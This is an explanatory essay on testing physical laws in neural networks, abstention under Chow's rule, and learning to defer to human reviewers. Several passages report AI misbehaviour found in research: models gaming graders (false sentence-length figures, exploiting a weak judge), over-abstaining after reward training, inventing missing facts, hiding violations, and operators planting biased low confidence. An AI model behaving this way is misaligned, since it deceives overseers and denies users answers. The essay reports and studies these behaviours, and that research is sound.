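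The box of fluid shows that a bigger network doesn't always fix the problem. At the top corners, the fluid's speed has to jump from the lid's speed to zero, and no smooth network can reproduce a jump. When McShannon and Dietrich replaced the lid with one whose speed tapers off towards the corners, the normalised residual, which allows for the scale of the equation, fell by a factor of nine. Running L-BFGS for six times as long had made no difference. The idealised boundary had caused the high residual, even though the equation for the fluid was correct.

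Training can also fail when the law is true and the network is large enough. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed this with one of the simplest equations in physics, which describes a wave moving at constant speed without changing shape. The exact solution is known, so they could measure the network's error. Ordinary training worked at low speeds, but at a speed of 30 (in the units of the problem) the average error was 90%, and the network matched the wave only at the start of its motion.

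They then trained the same network at a low speed and raised the speed in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. At a speed of 30, the error fell to 2%. The final equation and the network were the same in both cases, so neither could have caused the failure. In ordinary training, the optimiser had got stuck at settings with a high loss.

Changing the penalty weight did not solve the problem. The loss became harder to minimise as the weight increased, but with a smaller weight the equation had too little influence on the network. A designer who didn't know the exact solution might have seen a large residual at every weight and rejected a true law.

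### Evidence against a law

A designer should try to rule out a training failure before concluding that the law is wrong. One check is to train the same network on an equally difficult case with a known solution. If the network fails there too, its failure on the original problem is little evidence against the law. Training in stages or with a larger network can also help, since either may lower the residual without any change to the law.

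Evidence against a law then has to come from measurements that don't depend on it. The designer can set some measurements aside, train one network with the law and another without it, and see which better predicts the measurements set aside. This comparison correctly identifies both the right and wrong laws in all four of Ma and colleagues' problems, since adding the wrong law to the data made predictions worse and adding the right law improved them. In the beam problem, the right law reduced the error from 0.419% to 0.046%.

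The comparison can still make a true law look false if the penalty causes training to fail, as it did with the sliding wave. Poor training can also hide a false law. When McShannon and Dietrich compared their fluid networks with a published benchmark, those trained with the wrong Reynolds number had at most 1.8 times the error of those trained with the right one, and in one group were hardly worse. The networks with the right number were already 10% to 63% off, so the extra error from the wrong number was hard to see.

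A small prediction error doesn't prove that a law is right. Fock (2026), in *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, simulated heat that spreads at several rates, then fitted a law that allows only one. With 7% noise in the measurements, the prediction error was smaller than the noise, but the fitted rate was 30% off.

Fitting the law separately to different periods can reveal this kind of error. Suppose half of a signal decays at a rate of 1 per second and the other half at 3 per second. A single-rate law fitted at the start gives a rate of 2 per second, but fitted after one second it gives about 1.24, because most of the fast half has decayed by then. If the single-rate law were true, both periods would give the same rate, apart from noise. In Fock's simulation, the fitted rate changed by 27% between successive quarters of the recording.

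Fock combines this check with a test of whether the differences between the predictions and the measurements look like pure noise. That test rejected both wrong laws in the main experiment every time. It also rejected true laws when the network had stopped training too early, so Fock fits the law a second time with an exact formula in place of the network. If the problem disappears, the training was at fault. This second fit requires an equation with a convenient exact solution, which many equations don't have.

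The test can also miss a wrong law. It loses power when noise exceeds 7%, and it failed to detect a missing reaction term over part of the range Fock tried. It also detects nothing if the law is wrong only about something the measurements can't pick up, such as a component of the heat that died away before recording began. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't help then, and the designer would need a different experiment, perhaps one that starts recording earlier.

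## When should a model withhold or flag an answer that breaks a constraint?

Testing whether a law is wrong takes measurements and time, and a model in use usually has to respond before anyone has run the tests. Abstaining avoids some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones, so the designer has to decide how confident the model must be before it answers.

### Chow's rule

The standard method is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on pattern recognition. The model answers only if answering scores higher on average than abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −k, and an abstention 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (k = 1), and 90% if it does nine times as much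 harm (k = 9).

Researchers usually evaluate selective prediction by coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those questions. Suppose a pillow tracker answers all 100 clips and gets 12 wrong, so its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 12%. If it withholds its 20 least confident answers, 8 of which are wrong, coverage falls to 80% and selective risk to 5%. The tracker avoids 8 wrong answers but loses 12 right ones, so despite the lower error rate, withholding is worthwhile only if k is above 1.5.

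Selective risk also depends on which answers the model is least confident about. Recalibrating the model so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time makes the threshold easier to choose. But Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the usual ways of recalibrating leave the answers in the same order of confidence, so the tracker would still withhold the same 20 clips. Choosing better clips to withhold requires information that changes the order, which a broken constraint can provide. For example, Kang and colleagues' video rules caught errors that the model had made with high confidence.

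### Adding a penalty for violations

Suppose an answer that breaks the constraint loses a further m, whether it is right or wrong. It then scores p − k(1 − p) − m on average, so the model should give it only if

p > (k + m)/(1 + k)

With k = 1 and m = 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. A tracker that is 80% sure the pillow is on a shelf should report the shelf, for an average score of 0.1. If it is only 70% sure, the shelf would score −0.1 on average and the free-fall answer would score −0.4, so the tracker should abstain. Under the answer-time penalty described earlier, the tracker always reports one of the two answers. Here it reports the shelf if that answer's probability is above 75%, reports the fall if it is below 50%, and abstains in between.

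At m = 1 the threshold reaches 100% for every k, and the penalty amounts to a ban. Even an answer that is certain to be right scores 1 − m = 0, which is no better than abstaining. A designer who raises m as a precaution can therefore create a hard constraint by accident.

A penalty m above zero makes sense if the violation does some harm of its own, or if the model is overconfident when it breaks the constraint. If neither is true and the model's confidence already accounts properly for the constraint, Chow's threshold is correct without m, and the penalty only discards good answers. Suppose the model's violating answers are right 25 percentage points less often than its confidence implies. An answer with 75% confidence is then right half the time, and with k = 1, setting m to 0.5 corrects the threshold exactly. In general, the m that corrects for overconfidence is the overconfidence multiplied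 by 1 + k. Measuring the overconfidence takes a sample of violations with known answers.

An m that suits one model may be far too high for its successor. In the earlier example, 100 of the weak model's violating answers were wrong and 5 were right, so withholding all of them is worthwhile if k is above 0.05. The strong model gave 2 wrong violating answers and 9 right ones, so the same policy is worthwhile only if k is above 4.5.

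A designer can apply these scores when the model answers or use them as rewards in training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how training can go wrong. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. In one test, a small language model earned r for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem, b for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, it should answer when p is greater than b/r. (This is the same rule as before. Adding k to each of the earlier scores gives 1 + k, 0 and k, and changes no decision.)

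Before training, the model got 70% of the problems right when it answered. If b/r is well above 70%, the model should abstain on hard problems and still answer the easy ones. But an update on one problem also shifts the model's behaviour on others. When b was high enough, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of the test problems. This never happened when answering earned a higher average reward than "I don't know". A reward meant to teach selective abstention can teach a model to abstain on nearly everything.

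### Too little evidence, or evidence that conflicts

A tracker might abstain on a blurred clip because it can't locate the pillow. It might also abstain on a sharp clip that shows the pillow at 1.16 metres, because the law of free fall rules out that height. A better camera would help with the blurred clip but would only make the conflict in the sharp one clearer.

In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, a paper still awaiting peer review, O'Neill and Costello (2026) give a formal version of this distinction. Their classifier predicts whether people have some trait, such as a high income, from a few recorded characteristics. It must treat people with identical records identically, so for each such group it can predict only that everyone has the trait or that nobody does. The prediction must also be statistically plausible given the data.

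In one example, three of the six people in a group have the trait. By O'Neill and Costello's formula, there is about a 5% chance that another six people from the same population would include nobody with the trait, so the data rule out neither permitted prediction. The classifier then chooses between them using evidence from the larger groups these people belong to. In another example, 51 of 100 people have the trait. The chance that another hundred would include nobody with it, or nobody without it, is practically zero. Both permitted predictions contradict the data, so the classifier abstains.

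More data of the same kind would strengthen that conflict. O'Neill and Costello suggest sending such cases to a human or recording further characteristics that divide the group. If the format allows it, a simpler option is to answer "About 51% of people like this have the trait," which fits the data and treats everyone alike. The conflict arises only because people decided to restrict the classifier to yes or no.

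A model that abstains whenever evidence is thin would probably withhold answers from minorities more often, because they are more likely to have records that few other people share. In a well-known set of US census records, 37% of non-white people belong to groups of 25 or fewer with identical records, compared with 9% of white people.

Another way to separate the two kinds of abstention is to count the answers that remain possible. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) does part of this for image labels. Its system finds which labels are compatible with a few known examples and with a constraint on how quickly a classifier's scores can change between similar images. It reports the label if exactly one remains and abstains if several do. If none remained, the examples and the constraint would conflict. That can't happen in this method, because the constraint comes from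 a trained classifier that already satisfies it, but it can happen with a law that people have stated in advance.

Khosravani notes that agreement among the compatible classifiers doesn't guarantee a correct label. This matters when a constraint is doubtful, because a false constraint can rule out the right answer and leave a single wrong one, which the system would then report with no sign of doubt.

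A single confidence score can hide the difference between missing and conflicting evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against published sentences. It breaks a claim into conditions and gives each condition two scores, one for the strongest support found in any sentence and one for the strongest contradiction. For a claim with one essential condition, confidence is the gap between the two scores. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 give a confidence of 0.05, and so do scores of 0.06 and 0.01. The first condition has strong evidence on both sides and the second has almost none, but a confidence threshold can't distinguish them. The system labels conditions as contradicted or missing at an earlier step, so it could report that label when it abstains. Any system that abstains should probably do the same, since the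 user needs to know whether to look for more evidence or to question the rule.

### Solving a case and checking it

Language models often fail to abstain when facts conflict, even when they can detect the conflict. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested this on US tax law in *Solving Versus Verifying*. They gave six models the relevant law and a description of a taxpayer, and asked for the tax due, or an empty answer if the facts did not determine it. The constraint here is that the stated facts of a case must not contradict each other, so the question breaks the constraint, not the answer.

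They started with 91 sound cases and made two kinds of faulty ones. In 78, they removed a number that the calculation needs. In 108, they added a sentence that contradicts another, so that, for example, Alice and Bob file their taxes both jointly and separately. On the sound cases, four of the models gave 89% to 97% of their answers within 10% of the correct amount. These four abstained on 27% to 92% of the cases with a missing number. On the contradictory cases, they abstained on 0% to 15%, and in 63% to 76% they gave the same amount as if the added sentence were not there.

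Sadowski and Chudziak then added a separate call to the same model, which received the same text but only had to classify the facts as sound, incomplete or contradictory. If it classified them as contradictory, the system discarded the tax figure and abstained.

| Model | Abstained on contradictory cases, solving only | Abstained with the extra check | Accuracy lost on sound cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
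| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0 |

The check raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 70% and 83%, and lowered accuracy on sound cases by 0 to 5.1 percentage points. The last two models lost no accuracy, but they had little to lose, since they answered without step-by-step reasoning and got only 30% and 18% of the sound cases right.

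With GPT-5 mini, the check loses 5.1 right answers per hundred sound cases and prevents about 76 unsupported answers per hundred contradictory ones. Under Chow's scoring, if the penalty for an unsupported answer equals the reward for a right one, the check is worth using once about 6% of real cases contain a contradiction. If the penalty is ten times the reward, 0.7% is enough. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the check lost no right answers, so its only drawback is the extra call.

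The check works because the system acts only on reports of a contradiction. On the sound cases, the models reported that facts were missing 80% of the time, often details a strict reader could reasonably ask for, such as the taxpayer's age. A system that abstained on any reported problem would have withheld most of its right answers.

The four accurate models caught 95% to 97% of strict contradictions, such as filing jointly and separately in the same year. They caught only 30% to 59% of conflicts when a case mentioned a child and the added sentence claimed that there were no dependents. But a child counts as a dependent only if tests of age and support are met, so the models may have been right not to flag some of these cases. The same check would be less conclusive for an empirical law, which may itself be wrong.

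### Reasoning models and abstention

Fine-tuning models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark combines 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. The rate of correct abstention fell by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science questions. In many failures, the model invented the missing information and then solved the problem.

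The 24% comes from only two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, each compared with the ordinary model it was built from, but other results in the study point the same way. Tülu 3's developers released versions from successive stages of training, and abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Letting s1 reason for longer made it more accurate but either didn't improve abstention or made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

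Chow's rule suggests a reason. If training gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, then k and the threshold are both zero, so the best policy is to guess every time. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly suggest that the reward favours confident and definite answers.

The models seem to fail more at reporting problems than at detecting them. Their reasoning text often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain openly. This fits the tax results, where the same models ignored contradictions while solving but identified them when asked a separate question.

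Results for newer models are less consistent. In the tax study, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often when a number was missing (92%) and Qwen3.7-Plus least often (27%), though both are reasoning models. The two models that answered without reasoning first abstained 60% and 85% of the time. The instructions explicitly offered the option of an empty answer, which probably increased abstention.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about images and documents. On one set of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 abstained 4.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.2%. A strongly worded instruction to abstain raised these figures to 37.2% and 41.5%. Adding a separate verifier to a system built on Claude raised abstention to between 75% and 92%, but accuracy on the answerable questions was then only 36% to 40%. This trade-off was far worse than in the tax study, so the benefit of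 a separate check depends on the task. These figures may not hold for the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. But a designer who wants a model to abstain should at least tell it that it may, and test how often it does.

### Withholding, flagging or showing both answers

When a model abstains, the user can look elsewhere for an answer. That is reasonable for a blurred clip, where the tracker's output isn't useful. But if a sharp clip contradicts free fall, withholding the answer also hides the evidence that something is holding the pillow up.

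Abstention can also be abused. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can train a model to have artificially low confidence for chosen groups of people. The model then withholds answers from them, while its overall accuracy stays high. An outsider would need to audit the confidence scores to tell this apart from real uncertainty.

A flag preserves that evidence and changes the confidence that Chow's rule requires. Suppose a flagged wrong answer has a penalty of only 0.2, because the user usually catches it, and a flagged right answer is worth only 0.8, because the user sometimes rejects it. The flagged answer is then worth giving when p is above 20%, compared with 50% for an unflagged answer with k = 1. If nobody reads the flag, the threshold goes back to 50%. The reader is often another program. In the setting that Sadowski and Chudziak had in mind, software passes the tax figure on, and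 a warning beside it would have no effect unless someone had written code to handle it, so an empty answer is safer.

The system can also show the answer that breaks the constraint next to the best one that obeys it. The tracker might report "1.16 metres if something is supporting the pillow, 0.78 if it is falling". The user can then see what to check, which a flag on one answer may not make clear. With k = 1 and 80% confidence, reporting only the shelf answer scores 0.6 on average. Showing both scores higher if one of them is certain to be right, the user can find out which, and the effort of doing so is counted as a deduction of less than 0.4.

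Offering both answers only works if the user has some way to choose between them. A user who always picks the answer that obeys the rule would be right 20% of the time, for an average score of −0.6, which is worse than getting no answer. For the gluon amplitudes, an expert who was shown both "zero" and the new formula could have checked the formula by hand. Someone without that training would probably have chosen zero, because that was the textbook answer.

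It therefore seems best to withhold answers when there is little evidence for them, and to show them when good evidence conflicts with a rule that might be wrong. Showing both answers is better than a flag if the user has an easy test to decide between them.

### Will a model report its own violations?

Software can flag a violation when it can check the constraint, such as a sum or a law of motion. For a rule like "do what the user meant", the model may be the best source of information about whether it complied. But training that penalises violations can also teach the model not to report them.

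Suppose each violation that is reported or found carries a penalty of 0.5, and an automatic checker finds 20% of violations. A model that reports a violation receives a penalty of 0.5, while one that leaves it out receives 0.1 on average. Reporting leads to the lower expected penalty only if the penalty for an unreported violation that the checker finds is more than 2.5. Raising the penalty for all violations doesn't help, because it raises the expected penalties for reporting and not reporting in the same proportion.

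OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this conflict. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is told to write a "confession" that lists the explicit and implicit constraints the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any ambiguities. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the arrangement to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour.

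In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put the figures 12 and 18 after them, which might fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met this constraint.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers rather than of violations, so the model would have left about 9% of its violations unreported if it broke instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed cases to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

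In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. According to OpenAI, this is because an honest account is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one. The result is encouraging for rules that nobody can check reliably, because the method doesn't need labels showing whether the model complied. However, OpenAI developed the method itself and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

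The explanation may also stop holding for more capable models. According to an objection on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, honesty is probably easier today, but a model's report that its answer is fine may be as hard for a judge to verify as the answer itself. A model that can predict which false reports will pass then has no particular reason to be honest. The objection seems right, and it matters most for superhuman models, whose supervisors are least able to check the answer or the report.

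Too large a reward for reporting problems can also lead models to report problems that don't exist. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs had bugs. The models received one reward for a bug report with an example that made the program fail, and another for calling a program correct, a claim the software did not check. When the reward for bug reports was too small, the models called buggy programs correct. When the average reward for reporting a buggy program was three times the reward for calling it correct, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. These false reports received no reward, but the models carried the habit over from buggy programs, where reports were rewarded. Rewarding confessions could similarly produce false ones, although OpenAI's judge also gives inaccurate confessions a lower score.

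Confessions could be particularly useful when the constraint is in doubt. A tracker that reports "this breaks free fall, and the pillow appears to be resting on something" gives its designer a reason to re-examine the rule. But the designer has to keep the two rewards separate even after the first round of training. If the designer uses the reports to find violations and penalises them in the next version, reporting again leads to a penalty, and the reports are likely to stop.

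## When should the case go to a human?

When a system abstains, somebody usually still has to answer the question. If the designer knows who that will be, the decision to abstain can depend on both how likely the model is to be wrong and how likely that reviewer is to be right.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of involving a person. Under human oversight, the person sees each of the model's answers and accepts or rejects it. Under deferral, the system assigns each case to either the model or the person, and whichever receives it decides alone. Deferral takes much less of the reviewer's time, but it needs a rule for choosing which cases go to the person.

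### The most accurate rule

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer. They score the whole system instead of the model alone, so that each case counts the loss of whoever decides it:

system loss = (1 − s) × model's loss + s × reviewer's loss

Here s is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model answers. Abstaining when confidence is low amounts to replacing the reviewer's loss with a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the reviewer does equally well on every case, but reviewers rarely do. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

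Suppose that the model's best answer to a question is right with probability p, and the reviewer is right with probability r. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever r is at least p. If each review also has a cost c, measured in errors, the system should defer when

r − c > p

With c = 0.05, one wrong answer counts as much as twenty reviews. A model that is 55% sure should still answer if the reviewer would be right only half the time, while a model that is 90% sure should defer if the reviewer would be right 99% of the time. Any confidence threshold between 55% and 90% gets both wrong, because it sends the first case to the reviewer and has the model answer the second.

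The harm done by errors affects this rule only because the reviewer's time has value. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −k, as in Chow's rule, and each review subtracts 0.2 from the score. Deferring to the reviewer is worthwhile if r, the reviewer's chance of being right, exceeds p, the model's chance, by more than 0.2/(1 + k). That margin is 10 percentage points for k = 1 and 2 points for k = 9. If r and p are both below Chow's threshold of k/(1 + k), the system should abstain.

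### Training the rule

Mozannar and Sontag minimise a surrogate loss because the number of errors doesn't change smoothly as training adjusts the network. The surrogate is smoother, and its minimum gives the same decisions. They add one output to the network, "send this to the reviewer", and treat it as another label. On each training case, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label. If the reviewer got that case right, the loss also includes the negative logarithm of the probability of the extra output.

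Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first of which is right 60% of the time, and a reviewer is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the three outputs are 33%, 22% and 44%, in proportion to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The extra output is the largest, so the system defers. If the reviewer were right only half the time, the outputs would be 40%, 27% and 33%, and the model would answer. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore arrives at the optimal rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) credit Mozannar and Sontag with the first surrogate loss for deferral that has this property.

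When Mozannar and Sontag trained an image classifier with their own version of Madras and colleagues' loss, the classifier learned never to defer to the human reviewer. It fit its training images almost perfectly, so its own loss fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same.

They also tested their method on small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people, and simulated an average reviewer by picking one of each photograph's labels at random. The reviewer alone was right 95.2% of the time. In the combined system, the model answered 52% of the questions, getting 99.2% of them right, and the reviewer answered the rest. The system was right 96.3% of the time, a small improvement over the reviewer alone, and cut the reviewer's work by about half.

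The guarantee doesn't hold for less flexible models. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies linear models, which divide cases with a single straight boundary. It proves that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier and deferral rule that together do much better than guessing, even when some such pair would make no errors. The paper also proposes a different surrogate loss. When the reviewer is right, this loss adds the probabilities of the right label and of deferring before taking the logarithm, so the network isn't penalized for failing to learn the cases it hands over. The model may then be poor at those cases, which matters if no reviewer is available.

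One set of experiments suggests that learned deferral may be no better than a confidence threshold when the reviewers are real people. On three tasks with simulated data or reviewers, the learned method was 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than handing over the cases on which the model was least confident. On nine tasks with answers from real people, it was ahead on four and behind on five, never by more than 1.4 points. The simulated reviewers had sharply defined strengths, such as perfect accuracy on half of the image classes and random guesses on the rest. Many cases that are hard for the model are probably hard for real people too, so a learned rule has fewer differences in ability to exploit.

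As a first attempt, Mozannar and colleagues recommend training one model to answer and another to predict the reviewer's mistakes, then sending the case to the reviewer when the reviewer is more likely than the first model to be right. They say this often outperforms the confidence threshold, but in their results it did so on only three of the nine tasks with real people.

### Sending every violation to a human

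A designer can skip the training and send every answer that breaks the constraint to a reviewer. This improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those answers. In the earlier comparison of two models, the weak one was right in 5 of its 105 violations, so even a reviewer who is right 10% of the time would improve on it. The strong one was right in 9 of 11, so a reviewer would have to be right more than 82% of the time.

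Now suppose a model breaks a constraint on 1,000 questions. Its answers are right on 600 of them, and reviewers would be right on 500. Sending all of them to reviewers loses 100 right answers, even before counting the reviewers' time. The loss is 100 however the errors overlap, but the overlap determines how much a more selective rule could gain. Suppose it looks like this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
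|---|---|---|
| Model right | 300 | 300 |
| Model wrong | 200 | 200 |

The system gains a right answer each time it defers one of the 200 questions that only the reviewer gets right, and loses one each time it defers one of the 300 that only the model gets right. Deferring any of the 300 questions that both get right or the 200 that both get wrong doesn't change the total. A rule that deferred exactly the 200 questions that only the reviewer gets right would get 800 answers right, compared with 600 for the model alone.

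No rule can pick out those 200 exactly without knowing the answers, but a rule may be able to pick out a kind of question that reviewers answer better than the model. Suppose that on 200 of the 1,000 questions, reviewers can look up a record that the model never receives. Reviewers get 180 of these right, and the model gets 80. On the other 800, the model gets 520 right and reviewers get 320. Deferring only the questions with a record gives 180 + 520 = 700 right answers, compared with 600 for the model alone, which is half of the possible gain.

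A poor deferral rule can produce fewer correct answers than never deferring. If a rule defers 40% of the 200 questions that only the reviewer gets right, it gains 80 correct answers. If it also defers 30% of the 300 that only the model gets right, it loses 90. Because the second group is 1.5 times as large, a rule improves on never deferring only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to defer a question from the first group as one from the second.

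A violation helps decide whether the case should go to a human because it affects p, the probability that the model's answer is right. If the constraint has no exceptions, p is zero and the case should go to any reviewer whose chance of being right exceeds the cost of asking. If the constraint is doubtful and the model is accurate, a violation may barely lower p.

### The need for known answers

The methods described so far need both the true answer and the reviewer's answer to each training question. Mozannar and colleagues note that this makes the data expensive to collect. People who stated a constraint because they had no true answers have a more basic problem, since they cannot supply this data.

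A team might train the rule using the constraint in place of true answers, counting any answer that obeys the constraint as right. The model would then be wrong in every violation by definition, and a reviewer who obeyed the constraint even some of the time would look more accurate on those cases. If reviews cost little, the trained rule would send every violation to a human, which a simple policy could do without training.

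Mozannar and Sontag found a way to use fewer reviewer answers. In the photograph experiment, they trained a network on reviewer answers for 5,000 images to predict when the reviewer would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of reviewer answers for another 50,000. All 55,000 images still needed true labels.

A more promising option is to sample violations and determine the correct answers with more effort than an ordinary review allows. In Mozannar and colleagues' example of chest X-rays, the true label could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the reviewer is a single radiologist who took no part in that consensus. This catches mistakes that individuals make from haste or inexperience, but not an assumption that most of the profession shares, such as the belief that the gluon amplitudes were zero.

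For a simple rule, the sample can be fairly small. In the example of 1,000 violations, the model is right 10 percentage points more often than the reviewers, and about 200 violations with known answers would put that gap two standard errors from zero. On the questions with a record, the reviewers are right 50 points more often, so about two dozen would be enough. However, someone has to think of sorting the questions by whether there is a record. A network can search for such distinctions itself, but it needs many more examples.

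### A model that is better at everything

A reviewer can be less accurate than the model overall and still improve the system. Madras and colleagues showed this using data on criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. They used a second network as the reviewer and reversed 30% of its predictions for defendants of below-average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The trained referral rule sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either network alone.

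The simulated reviewer had a large advantage, though. It knew whether each defendant later committed a violent offence, which reveals the answer for everyone who did. The experiment shows that a trained rule can find the cases where a reviewer is better, but it doesn't measure how often such cases occur with a real reviewer and a strong model.

If the model is more accurate than the reviewer on every kind of case that the rule can recognise, r − c is never above p and the optimal rule never defers. More data or a better surrogate loss would only make the system more consistent in not deferring. Any remaining reason for human review must be something other than the accuracy of the answer at hand. The system loss doesn't include any such reason, so the designer has to add it explicitly.

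Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, derive the most accurate rule for when to defer to a human, subject to conditions set by the designer. For example, the designer can require that humans decide certain kinds of case, or limit how often the model decides cases unlike those it was trained on.

Accountability fits the first condition well. A hospital might require a doctor to make certain decisions so that patients can hold somebody responsible. The designer can then calculate how many errors the requirement adds. On the 800 questions without a record, the model is right 65% of the time and the reviewers 40%, so giving 100 of these questions to reviewers adds 25 errors on average. People may decide that accountability is worth the additional errors, but they should know about them when they decide.

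Another reason for review is to find out whether the constraint is wrong. The reviewer doesn't have to make the decision, because the system can use the model's answer while the reviewer studies the case. The review then takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. A modest random sample may be enough. If the constraint is at fault in 10% of violations, a random sample of 30 violations has a 96% chance of including at least one such case, though the reviewer may still not recognise it.

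If reviewers see only the answers that break the constraint, they will miss errors in cases where the constraint doesn't hold but the model follows it anyway. If the pillow is on a shelf and the tracker reports that it kept falling, the answer is wrong but obeys the law of free fall, so no reviewer sees it. Training with a heavy penalty makes such errors more likely. To find them, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the answers that obey the constraint.

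### Limited reviewer time

Reviewers often have time for only a small share of the cases that would benefit from review. Mozannar and colleagues therefore cap the share of cases that the system may defer, which they call a coverage constraint. Under a cap, it is best to defer the cases where r exceeds p by the most. In the example of 1,000 violations, a 10% cap lets reviewers decide 100 of the 200 questions with a record, which gains 50 right answers on average.

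If the system cannot tell those questions apart, it can choose the half at random. Charusaie and Samadi show that random choice also makes the calculation much easier. If the rule has to treat identical cases identically, it must send the reviewers all of a group of such cases or none of it. Filling the reviewers' time is then like packing a bag with items of different sizes and values, for which no fast exact method is known. Allowing the rule to send a random share of a group removes this difficulty.

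A cap on the average share of cases sent to human review doesn't prevent many difficult cases from arriving at once. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue. The system receives each question with the model's answer and a confidence level, then either accepts the answer or puts the question in the queue. Wrong answers, reviews and waiting all carry penalties. The best policy defers a question if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as the queue grows.

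In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrives in every round, and the reviewer finishes one in 35% of rounds. For the last question in a run, the formulas send an answer to review if the model's confidence is below 69% when the queue is empty, 35% when four questions are waiting, and 9% when seven are. An answer with the same chance of being wrong can therefore go to a human when the queue is short and straight to the user when it is long. This is the right policy if the penalties are right, but it would surprise a user who expects the system to send all doubtful answers to a human.

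The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at the start, and the system can estimate it only from answers that a reviewer has checked. If the system relies on simple averages and the first few answers checked at some confidence level all happen to be right, it may accept every later answer at that level without review, and so never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate.

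To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues' method, KL-PBD, uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy. It starts by assuming an accuracy of zero at every level, so it defers often unless the queue is too long. After each review, it uses the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the results so far, instead of the average. The estimate approaches the true accuracy as reviews accumulate, and the system stops deferring at the levels where the model has proved reliable.

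They simulated runs of 100,000 questions with two small language models and three question sets, measuring confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. On these questions, a simple policy that treated the share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as a variant of KL-PBD. Avoidable cost is the cost above that of the best policy for someone who already knows the model's accuracy at every confidence level. On two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, the simple policy was generally competitive with the original KL-PBD.

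The method learns from reviews during use, so it needs no labelled data beforehand. It still depends on reviewers to supply correct answers, because Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. If a reviewer rejected correct answers because they broke a false constraint, the system would record those answers as the model's errors. Its estimate of the model's accuracy on such questions would then stay low, and it would keep sending those questions to the same reviewer.

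Reviewers may also become less accurate as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy vary with the number of cases already handled and uses that number in each decision. The designer also sets lower and upper limits on the reviewer's share of the work. A lower limit could help keep humans involved when the most accurate rule would leave them out.

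### An expert who is always right

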